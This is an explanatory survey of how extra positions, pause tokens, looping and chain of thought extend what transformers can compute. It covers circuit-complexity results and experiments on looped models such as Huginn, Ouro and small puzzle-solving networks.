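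Some problems need only more width, meaning more positions computing in parallel. In 3SUM, for example, the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The list 7, −3, 5, −9, 2 contains ten triples, and only 7, −9 and 2 sum to zero. Suppose a transformer has ten extra positions, one for each triple. Attention at each position fetches its three numbers, and the perceptron adds them and checks whether the total is zero. In a later layer, the final position attends to all ten and detects whether any check succeeded. The checks don't depend on each other, so a list of 100 numbers, which has 161,700 triples, needs more positions but no more layers.

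Each position also has to compute which triple it handles. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) compute this from the position's number. They add $n^k$ blank tokens, called padding, one for each way of choosing $k$ items from a list of $n$, repeats included. With ten items numbered 0 to 9 and $k = 3$, for example, padding token 274 would handle items 2, 7 and 4.

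This method does far more work than necessary, and its only advantage is that the transformer does all the checks at once. On an ordinary computer, checking every triple takes time proportional to $n^3$, but a faster algorithm described in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) takes time proportional to $n^2$. Williams (2026) has since lowered the exponent to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

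In a chain of pointers, each numbered cell contains the number of another cell. If cell 1 contains 4, cell 4 contains 7, cell 7 contains 2 and cell 2 contains 8, then four lookups from cell 1 lead to cell 8. The obvious method does one lookup per layer, or one per pass in a looped transformer, so following $k$ pointers takes $k$ steps in series. Extra positions don't speed up this method, because each lookup needs the cell number produced by the previous one.

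A shortcut can speed this up, but it still needs depth. In the first round, every cell replaces its pointer with the pointer of the cell it points to. Cell 1 now points two steps ahead, to cell 7, and cell 7 points two steps ahead, to cell 8. In the second round, cell 1 copies cell 7's new pointer and so points to cell 8. Each round doubles the distance, so following $k$ pointers takes about $\log_2 k$ rounds, or about ten for a chain of 1,000. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this doubling to find routes through networks.

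Positions can also replace depth by brute force. A transformer could use one position for each possible chain and check all the links of every chain at once. With 100 cells and ten pointers, that would take $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ positions.

### Pause tokens and circuits of fixed depth

Researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits to prove what width and depth can achieve. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of logic gates that takes zeros and ones as input. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

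The class $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth is the same for every input length $n$ and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial such as $n^3$. A gate may have any number of inputs. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ has the same limits on depth and size but also allows threshold gates, which make counting easy because they output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

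Parity belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^0$ but not to $\mathsf{AC}^0$. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, four threshold gates can test whether there are at least one, two, three and four ones, and they output 1, 1, 1 and 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so the number of ones is odd. A wide enough circuit can therefore solve parity in two layers, even though the task looks serial when a network switches state digit by digit.

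A transformer's place among these classes depends on its precision, the number of bits in each activation. At constant precision this number stays the same as the input grows. At logarithmic precision it grows in proportion to $\log n$, which is enough to count to $n$. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, study transformers with a fixed number of layers and vectors whose length grows with $\log n$. They prove the following:

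- At constant precision, transformers without pause tokens can solve only some of the problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$. With polynomially many pause tokens they can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$.
- At logarithmic precision, transformers with polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Without pause tokens they can solve no more than that, but London and Kanade could not prove that they solve fewer.

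The proof assigns a pause token to every gate and every wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers then compute one layer of the circuit. The first copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wires, and the second adds up the values on the wires at each gate.

The proof of a strict gain at constant precision compares circuit sizes. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can imitate any transformer without pause tokens, and $\mathsf{AC}^0$ includes problems that need bigger circuits. This argument allows different weights for every input length. If a single efficient procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade's proof of a gain needs more than polynomially many pause tokens. At logarithmic precision, the same argument would need a proof that some problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ requires a large enough circuit, which they lacked.

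London and Kanade also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that pause tokens cannot always replace layers. At constant precision, transformers with any given number of layers can solve fewer problems than transformers with some larger number, even if both have polynomially many pause tokens.

London and Kanade tested pause tokens on parity by training two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 to 300 digits. When they trained the models only on the final answer, no version did better than guessing at any length. They therefore also trained the intermediate positions to produce particular values, which they call hints. The $j$-th pause token had to indicate whether the input contained at least $j$ ones, as the threshold gates do.

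Without pause tokens, only the last position of a left-to-right transformer sees the whole input, so the other positions cannot produce these values. London and Kanade instead trained those positions to give the parity of the digits so far. This model's accuracy fell to chance by 100 digits. A third version, without pause tokens but with attention in both directions, received the threshold hints and was nearly perfect up to 200 digits, though the model with pause tokens did even better.

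The comparison with the left-to-right model is hard to interpret because the hints changed along with the pause tokens. The comparison with the two-way model is fairer, since both had the same kind of hint. It suggests that pause tokens do more than let additional positions see the whole input. London and Kanade think the tokens provide a separate workspace that makes routing information simpler.

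### Looping to logarithmic depth

In their work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal prove the same $\mathsf{TC}^0$ result for a slightly idealised transformer whose weights stay the same at every input length, and then add looping. If the number of passes grows in proportion to $(\log n)^d$ for an input of $n$ tokens, a transformer with polynomial padding can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^d$, which are those that polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve when their depth grows at the same rate. $\log_2 n$ grows slowly, from about 10 for a thousand tokens to about 20 for a million.

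*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that precision and depth largely determine what a padded transformer can compute, while other design choices matter much less. The main results are:

| Computation added to a fixed set of layers | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | At most $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Polynomially many blank tokens | $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
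| The same, with about $(\log n)^d$ passes | $\mathsf{AC}^d$ | $\mathsf{TC}^d$ |

Together, these classes for all whole numbers $d$ make up $\mathsf{NC}$, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Chain of thought with polynomially many steps reaches $\mathsf{P}$, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is a larger class unless $\mathsf{NC}$ and $\mathsf{P}$ are equal.

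Merrill and Sabharwal's work on logarithmic depth shows that a transformer can recognize regular languages by repeating a block of layers about $\log n$ times, where $n$ is the input length. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading from left to right. Tracking five cups through a series of shuffles is a problem of this kind. Two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a network can merge neighbouring pairs, then merge the results, and finish after about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer repeats a block of eight layers and adds nine layers at the end.

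Their other main result is about connectivity, the question of whether a route exists between two points in a network. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if some route from $i$ to $j$ has at most $2^\ell$ links. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

One padding token for each triple $(i,k,j)$ checks whether both halves of a route from $i$ to $j$ through $k$ exist. The transformer checks all the triples in parallel, as in the 3SUM example above, and each pass doubles the length of the routes it can find, as in the pointer example.

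The construction needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ points. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But it also needs $n^3$ padding tokens, or about two million for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion, so the number of positions would limit a real model long before the number of layers did.

At logarithmic precision, the proof that padding cannot replace repeated passes through the layers depends on the conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class for circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs. A transformer with fixed depth and polynomial padding stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If the conjecture holds, graph connectivity and the hardest regular languages lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

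AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but those results do not prove this separation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the refutation of a conjecture about the time needed to solve logic puzzles, but these transformer theorems do not depend on that conjecture. The proof that $\mathsf{VP} \neq \mathsf{VNP}$, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

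At constant precision, a limit on pause tokens can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Parity is outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$, so a fixed-depth network cannot solve it at every input length, even with polynomially many pause tokens. Parity is in $\mathsf{AC}^1$, because a circuit can combine the digits in pairs, then combine the results, and so on for about $\log_2 n$ rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested depth against width by training ordinary transformers, without loops, to combine permutations of five objects. Some had between 6 and 24 layers and vectors of length 512, while others had 6 layers and vectors of between 128 and 1,024 numbers. For each size, they recorded the longest sequence that the best training run handled with at least 95% accuracy. Fitting curves to these lengths gave

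$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7,$$

where $d$ is the number of layers, $w$ the vector length and $n$ the sequence length. On the first curve, going from 12 to 24 layers raises the length from about 55 to about 310. On the second, doubling the vector length from 512 to 1,024 raises it only from about 23 to about 30. The experiment supports the theory's prediction about depth, but the width it varied was that of the vectors, so it doesn't directly test extra positions.

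### Written and hidden reasoning

Chain of thought also adds serial steps, but each one has to pass through a written token. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) compare it with "latent thought", which covers looped transformers and models that feed a hidden vector back in as the next input. They represent a calculation as a graph with one node per operation. Chain of thought can work through the graph one node at a time, so the number of written steps corresponds to the graph's size. A looped transformer can complete a whole round of operations in each pass, so the number of passes corresponds to the graph's depth. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions in three rounds, which chain of thought can do in seven steps and a looped transformer in three passes.

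Xu and Sato prove that $(\log n)^k$ hidden passes at logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, whereas the same number of written steps can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$. Hidden passes are therefore stronger if these classes differ. The comparison counts steps, not total work. A looped transformer recomputes every position on every pass, and the construction needs vectors wide enough to hold many intermediate values at once. Xu and Sato argue that the comparison is fair because modern hardware handles this parallel work efficiently, so a step takes about as long with either method.

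In one set of experiments, a looped transformer reached 99.4% accuracy on arithmetic expressions after four passes, while chain of thought reached 82.5% after 64 steps. Chain of thought did better on edit distance, the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one string into another, with 94.8% after 64 steps compared with 90.7% for the looped transformer after eight passes.

Chain of thought also has an advantage in principle over hidden passes, because a model can choose its words at random. It can estimate how many solutions a problem has by sampling many candidates and checking them. Hidden passes are deterministic, so they cannot sample this way. Xu and Sato prove that chain of thought can approximate some counts that hidden passes cannot, assuming that randomised methods can efficiently approximate some counts that deterministic methods cannot.

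### What training finds

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as London and Kanade say of their own results. In their parity experiment, the models with pause tokens learned nothing useful until the hints spelled out the first layer of a known circuit. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment with permutations, training also supplied the correct running result at every position. Most training text for language models has no such labels. London and Kanade add that written reasoning usually sets out steps in sequence, which gives a model little practice in the parallel methods that pause tokens require.

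The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they are a poor guide to how much ten dots would help with an ordinary question. A model with 80 layers might already have enough depth for every question its users ask. London and Kanade could not rule out that a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve the same problems without pause tokens, so a measured gain might mean only that the extra positions made a solution easier to learn.

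### Parallel search and serial arithmetic

Search can be largely parallel, so a transformer could use extra positions to think ahead and not only to store information. If a game allows four moves at every turn, there are 64 possible sequences of three moves. A transformer could give each sequence its own position, work out and score the outcomes side by side, and choose the first move of the best one. That would meet Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search, and considering more sequences would take more positions rather than more layers. Serial computation also doesn't have to involve thinking ahead. Adding two long numbers by hand is serial because digits are carried from one column to the next, but it involves no future action.

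The same computation can be lookahead in one setting and not in another. If the points in the connectivity construction are positions in a game and the links are legal moves, a network that uses the resulting table of routes to choose its next move is looking ahead. If the points are cells in a list of pointers, the network is only looking something up, even though its weights and number of passes could be the same.

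## How much does repeating the same layers improve a model?

More passes let a looped transformer solve problems that a fixed number of layers cannot, but only if training produces a block of layers that is useful when repeated. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to the Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018). The Universal Transformer's version of ACT lets each position stop after a different number of passes. Later looped models have billions of parameters and often keep some layers outside the loop.

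The measured benefit of repeating a block is quite different depending on the baseline. Comparing a block that runs four times with the same block run once tests whether extra depth helps when the number of parameters is fixed. The other baseline is four different blocks, which use roughly the same computation but have more parameters, so this comparison tests whether the missing parameters matter.

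### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn-3.5B, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers: two opening layers ($P$), four repeated layers ($R$) and two closing layers ($C$). For input tokens $x$ and $r$ passes, it computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

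The two opening layers turn the tokens into vectors $e$. The initial state $s_0$ is filled with random numbers. Each pass combines the current state with $e$ and runs the result through the four repeated layers. After the last pass, the two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 passes, the depth is $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

Huginn receives $e$ again at every pass because an iterative method usually needs the original problem at each step. For example, Newton's method for the square root of 2 replaces an estimate $s$ with $(s + 2/s)/2$, where the 2 inside the parentheses specifies the number whose root is being computed. The random start encourages the network to reach the same final state wherever it begins.

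During training, Geiping and colleagues also drew the number of passes at random from a distribution with a mean of about 32. The draw was usually below the mean and occasionally far above it, so Huginn had to produce usable predictions at many depths. To save memory, they sent corrections back through only the last eight passes.

Two earlier attempts failed. In one, repeated passes made the vectors at all positions nearly identical. In the other, the network learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. Geiping and colleagues solved these problems by changing how the layers normalise their activations and lowering the learning rate.

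### Which tasks benefit from more passes

On SciQ, a set of school science questions, Huginn's accuracy rises from 84.8% with four passes to 93.6% with 16 and then levels off. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, its accuracy is no better than chance with four or eight passes and reaches 31.4% with 32. The largest change is on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where Huginn solves none with one pass and 42.1% with 32 under the more lenient of two marking rules.

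HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short description. In the curves that Geiping and colleagues plot, their model gets close to its peak accuracy on this test after only about eight passes. Their table seems to contradict this, because accuracy jumps from 48.65% at 16 passes to 65.21% at 32. A difference in how the rows were scored is a more likely cause of the jump than the extra passes.

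The useful number of passes also depends on the prompt. On the harder ARC science questions, Huginn's accuracy stops improving after 8 to 12 passes if the prompt contains no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. More passes apparently help the model use the additional information.

To measure the effect of looping, Geiping and colleagues trained a baseline with the same layers and data as Huginn but ran the layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, the baseline solved 2.2% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 10.2%. The relative difference was smaller on SciQ, where the baseline scored 73.2% and Huginn 80.6%. The baseline has as many parameters as Huginn but does far less computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took almost as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer. The comparison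 with the baseline shows that depth helps a model of a given size, but it doesn't test whether distinct layers would have helped more.

Repeating layers also did not replace written reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K was much lower when it was instructed not to write out its steps.

### Repeated layers against distinct layers

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared $k$ layers looped $L$ times with both $k$ layers run once and $kL$ distinct layers. On artificial tasks, the looped models nearly matched the models with distinct layers. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, one layer scored 0% when run once and 99.6% when run 12 times, while 12 distinct layers scored 100%. Another task was to trace a chain of 32 references back through a string of letters. One layer scored 49.0% when run once and 99.5% when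 run six times, while six distinct layers scored 99.6%.

Ordinary language gave a more mixed result. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and compared them with a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters:

| Layers | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 distinct | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
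| 12, one pass | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, two passes | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4, one pass | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, six passes | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers. Closed-book questions test memorised facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The reasoning primitives are small exercises such as finding $d$ when $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=a$ and $d=b$.

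Looping generally recovers reasoning better than memory. One comparison measured the gap between running four layers once and using 24 distinct layers. Looping the four layers six times closed 52% of that gap on closed-book questions, 61% on open-book questions, 77% on maths problems and 133% on the reasoning primitives. With 12 layers, the figure for maths problems is 282%, mostly because the gap was only 2.6 points.

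Extra steps may not fully explain the improvement. Saunshi and colleagues also trained a model with 24 distinct layers and a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty did not change the depth or number of parameters and barely affected perplexity, but accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on maths problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on the reasoning primitives. Similar layers seem to help with these tasks even without added passes. However, a weaker penalty lowered accuracy on the primitives from 47.5% to 42.5%, so small differences in those scores deserve little weight.

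### The value of one more pass

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how far extra passes through the same layers can substitute for extra parameters. Every model in their main experiment was 20 layers deep. The first two and last two layers ran once, and the other 16 were either all distinct or came from repeating a smaller block: eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. At a given width, the models therefore did nearly the same computation per token with different numbers of parameters.

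They trained 116 models and fitted their prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ to

$$\mathcal{L} = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}.$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number inside it, $r$ is the number of passes and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. Repeating a block would be as good as adding distinct blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, and would not help at all if $\varphi$ were 0.

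The fit gave $\varphi = 0.46$, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. With four passes, the parameters in the block are therefore as useful as $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ times as many parameters used once, but the block needs four times as much computation. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. A developer who is short of memory might accept the extra computation, but one who is short of computation would do better with distinct layers.

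The exponent depends on the design. It fell to 0.38 when training sent corrections back through only the later half of the passes, a shortcut similar to Huginn's. The shortcut still reduced the prediction error, because the computation it saved was used to train on more tokens. Adding parallel channels to carry information between passes raised the exponent to 0.65, so better designs may narrow the gap further.

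Schwethelm and colleagues could not confirm the advantage on reasoning. Their models showed no consistent differences on maths problems or reasoning primitives beyond the variation between runs. Their largest runs used 47 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what Saunshi and colleagues used, and the models may have been too weak for a difference to appear.

### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained the two versions of Ouro, the looped models that Popescu and colleagues used to test their stopping rules, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They started with eight passes through the full stack of layers but cut this to four because training became unstable.

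The smaller Ouro scored higher than Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters, on GSM8K (78.9% against 72.9%) but lower on MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). This fits the pattern of better reasoning and weaker memory, but Ouro's four passes use up most or all of the computation that its smaller size saves. The two models were also trained on different data, and the later stages of Ouro's training emphasised mathematics and code.

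Zhu and colleagues ran two controlled tests on small models. In the first, models memorised invented biographies containing details such as a person's birth date and employer. Models of the same size stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. In the second, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out any steps. On the longest expressions, with 24 operations, three layers run once scored 11.0%, the same three layers looped four times scored 92.2%, and 12 distinct layers scored 34.8%.

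In that last comparison, the 12 distinct layers could have matched the looped model by holding four copies of its weights, so they must be harder to train on this task. Evaluating an expression means applying the same few rules repeatedly. Distinct layers have to learn those rules separately at each depth, whereas a looped block learns them once.

### Adding a loop to a finished model

A developer can also add a loop to an existing model. McLeish and colleagues did this in 2025 by gradually increasing the number of passes during further training. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, split the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into six opening layers, a block of 12 to repeat, and six closing layers. A small added component feeds the output of the opening layers back in before each repetition. With one pass, the modified model computes exactly what the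 original did.

The training task gives a scrambled list of rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve", then asks who has the object after a certain number of passes. At first, Shapiro gave the model the correct person after every pass during training. The model learned to take one step per pass, and kept doing so after Shapiro stopped grading the intermediate steps. It stayed at least 70% accurate up to 18 steps, about one and a half times the longest chain with graded steps. Training 6 million parameters worked almost as well as training 180 million (83.8% against 84.0% overall).

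Shapiro trained a model of the same size to write out each step. It scored 72% overall but only 2.5% on chains longer than ten steps, compared with 53% for the looped model. However, the looped model could barely do the same task in different wording without further training, and an attempt to teach it to choose its own number of passes failed.

### Where the gains stop

Running a model for more passes than it had in training often reduces its accuracy. The smaller Ouro's MMLU score rises from 41.2% with one pass to 67.5% with four, then drops to 64.5% with eight. The drop is much larger for a version of the larger Ouro trained to write out long reasoning. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it scores 76.4% with four passes and 39.3% with eight, probably because small errors at each token accumulate over a long written solution.

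Yang and colleagues found that gains can stop after a single extra pass even when training and testing use the same number. They trained 7-billion-parameter coding models on 18 trillion tokens and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults:

| Passes | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
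| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 34.3 |

To save time, these models give each position its left-hand neighbour's state from the previous pass instead of its own, so passes for different tokens can run at once. Yang and colleagues argue that this mismatch does about the same harm at every pass, while the benefit of another pass shrinks after the second. Ordinary looping doesn't have this mismatch, so the result doesn't show that looped models in general should stop at two passes.

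The explanation is only partly convincing. Yang and colleagues report that the mismatch exceeds the benefit by a factor of 30 to 45, but they measure the mismatch as a distance between vectors and the benefit as a change in output probabilities. These have different units, so their ratio means little. In the four-pass model, the change in output also doesn't vanish after the second pass but goes from 1.75 to 1.32 and then back up to 1.58.

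### Small networks that solve puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, are extreme examples of looping. They have only millions of parameters and are trained separately for each kind of puzzle. TRM repeatedly updates its current answer and a working state that helps improve that answer. For Sudoku, the training set contains 1,000 very hard puzzles, which the researchers turn into about a million by swapping digits and rearranging the grid.

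Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, introduced a variant of TRM called InfiLoop and compared its scores with those reported for earlier models:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
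| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9 | 87.4 | 49.1 | 13.6 |

In the ARC tests, a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. URM, another small model with 14 million parameters, scored higher still, with at least 53.8% and 16.0%. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters from early 2025, solved none of the Sudoku puzzles and 15.8% of ARC-AGI-1. The comparison favours the small networks because they had trained on the same kinds of puzzle.

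InfiLoop's advantage over TRM comes from how it carries its state from one pass to the next. TRM replaces its old state $h_{t-1}$ with the new output $z_t$. InfiLoop moves only part of the way:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1}),$$

where the network computes the step size $\gamma_t$, between 0 and 1, at each pass. When Li and colleagues trained both models with the same schedule of passes, TRM peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1% after 1,872, by which point InfiLoop had reached 90.9%. TRM had lost about a fifth of its solutions 36 updates after first finding them, while InfiLoop kept all of its own.

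InfiLoop continues to improve beyond 20,000 layer applications, but only slightly. On a fixed sample of puzzles, it solved 92.4% after 3,744 applications and 92.7% after 24,960, almost seven times as many.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, found that the value of more passes depends on the puzzle. They trained their own TRMs, which started from a higher accuracy. Running these models for longer raised accuracy on Sudoku from 86.0% to 98.1%. On mazes, it lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1% when the model had to choose which of its successive answers to return. Accuracy on mazes stayed at 91.6% when a separate checker could pick out any correct answer produced along the way, so the longer runs had found practically no new solutions and the model had sometimes discarded a correct one.

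Shi and colleagues then added an explicit search around the trained network. The search writes a tentative digit into an empty Sudoku cell, restarts the network, scores the resulting answer and selects which guesses to pursue. If this fails, it tries an equivalent version of the puzzle, for example with the digits relabelled. Accuracy rose to 99.7% on Sudoku and 99.1% on mazes, with far less computation than running the network for longer. In many of the remaining failures, the network had reached a wrong answer that further passes did not change.

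### What the passes might contain

Looping helps most clearly on tasks that need a chain of dependent operations, such as adding numbers, following references or evaluating nested expressions. Serial depth is enough to explain these gains without any lookahead, and repeating the same layers can often provide that depth. Shapiro's chain from Ben to Max to Eve, for example, only requires following one reference after another.

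A network could use its passes on Sudoku in at least two ways. One is iterative refinement, where it fills in every digit that the rules already force, then uses those digits to deduce more on the next pass. Another is much closer to search, where it tries a digit, works out what would follow, and abandons it on reaching a contradiction. Both methods take more passes on harder puzzles and can end with a correct grid, so measuring accuracy at different numbers of passes does not show which one the network uses.

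The search that Shi and colleagues added helped, which suggests that the network did not explore alternatives thoroughly by itself, though it may have considered some. Shapiro's model is easier to interpret because its training specified what each pass should compute. Huginn, Ouro and the puzzle solvers were trained only on correct final answers or the next word of a text, so researchers have to examine the intermediate states to find out what each pass computes.

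## What changes inside a network from one repetition to the next?

Researchers have examined the intermediate states of looped networks, first on small tasks where a person can check every step and later in language models. Some networks reach an answer and keep it, others work through a chain of steps, and a single network can do both in turn.

### Mazes and overthinking

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained looped image networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 squares in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). Given a picture of a maze, the network has to mark every square on the shortest route from start to goal. The test mazes were 13 × 13, and an answer counted only if every square was right. Networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of these larger mazes with 20 passes and more than 70% with 25. Networks with distinct layers always did worse than looped networks of equal depth.

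Schwarzschild and colleagues also used a running parity task, in which the network gives the parity after every digit. In the example they show, the intermediate outputs reveal that the network became confident about the digits from left to right, as a person working in that direction would, and settled the final ones only in the last pass.

These networks could not run for much longer, though. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that such networks often deteriorate when they run far beyond the number of passes used in training, until the output no longer makes sense. They call this overthinking, and they made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, supplies the original problem again at every pass:

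$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]),$$

where $x$ is the maze, $\phi_k$ the state after $k$ passes and $r$ the repeated block. The network then cannot lose the maze, even if its state degrades. Huginn later used the same device.

In the second change, Bansal and colleagues ran the network for a random number of passes during training, then trained it to reach the solution from the resulting state in a further random number of passes. This trains the network to repair a partly wrong state and discourages behaviour that works only at a particular pass. With both changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved mazes of 59 × 59 and 201 × 201 squares. They also settled into a fixed point, a state that a further pass leaves unchanged, and could run for thousands of passes without losing the answer.

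### Looking ahead or filling in dead ends

A network could solve these mazes without looking ahead, for example by repeatedly blocking every open square, other than the start or the goal, that has only one open neighbour, until nothing changes. A side passage ten squares long disappears in ten rounds. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated their mazes by depth-first search, which normally leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so removing the side passages leaves only the solution.

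Another method starts at the goal and spreads outwards, labelling each square with its distance from the goal. The route from the start then follows the decreasing numbers. These labels do contain information about the rest of the route, namely its length. Both methods compare neighbouring squares, which suits an image network, and both need more rounds on larger mazes, so a network that solves a 201 × 201 maze could be using either. Even distance labelling would count as lookahead only loosely, because the network marks the whole route at once instead of choosing a next move.

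A maze with a ring-shaped corridor would show which of the two methods the network uses. Every square on the ring has at least two open neighbours, so a network that filled in dead ends would never fill in any of the ring and would mark both ways round. If it measured distances instead, it would mark only the shorter way.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, conclude that networks of this kind can suffer from goal misgeneralization, which means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, a network meant to find the shortest route might instead learn to block the dead ends. More varied training data fixed some of the failures but did not help the networks extrapolate to harder problems. The results on huge mazes are evidence that the network learned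 a procedure that scales with size, which is a weaker claim than that it learned a general method for finding routes.

### Does Huginn work out intermediate results first?

Huginn's passes are harder to interpret because ordinary text does not specify what a correct intermediate state would be. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* therefore used arithmetic, where the intermediate results are known. The questions combine three one-digit numbers, as in 2 × 3 + 1, and Huginn had to answer without writing out any steps. If it worked in steps internally, 6 should become prominent in its activations before 7.

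Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. The analysis kept 67 of the correct ones, all with single-digit results and an intermediate result that differed from the final one. At each of 16 passes, the researchers recorded how highly the intermediate and final results ranked among all the tokens Huginn could output. Both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples, their order reversed at around the sixth pass. The model might have been revising its answer based on the intermediate result, but the paper leaves this open.

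More passes also did little to improve Huginn's accuracy on longer problems when it could not write out its reasoning. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.11% with four passes to 4.93% with 32, and was 4.62% with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was 24.87% or 38.13%, depending on the marking rule.

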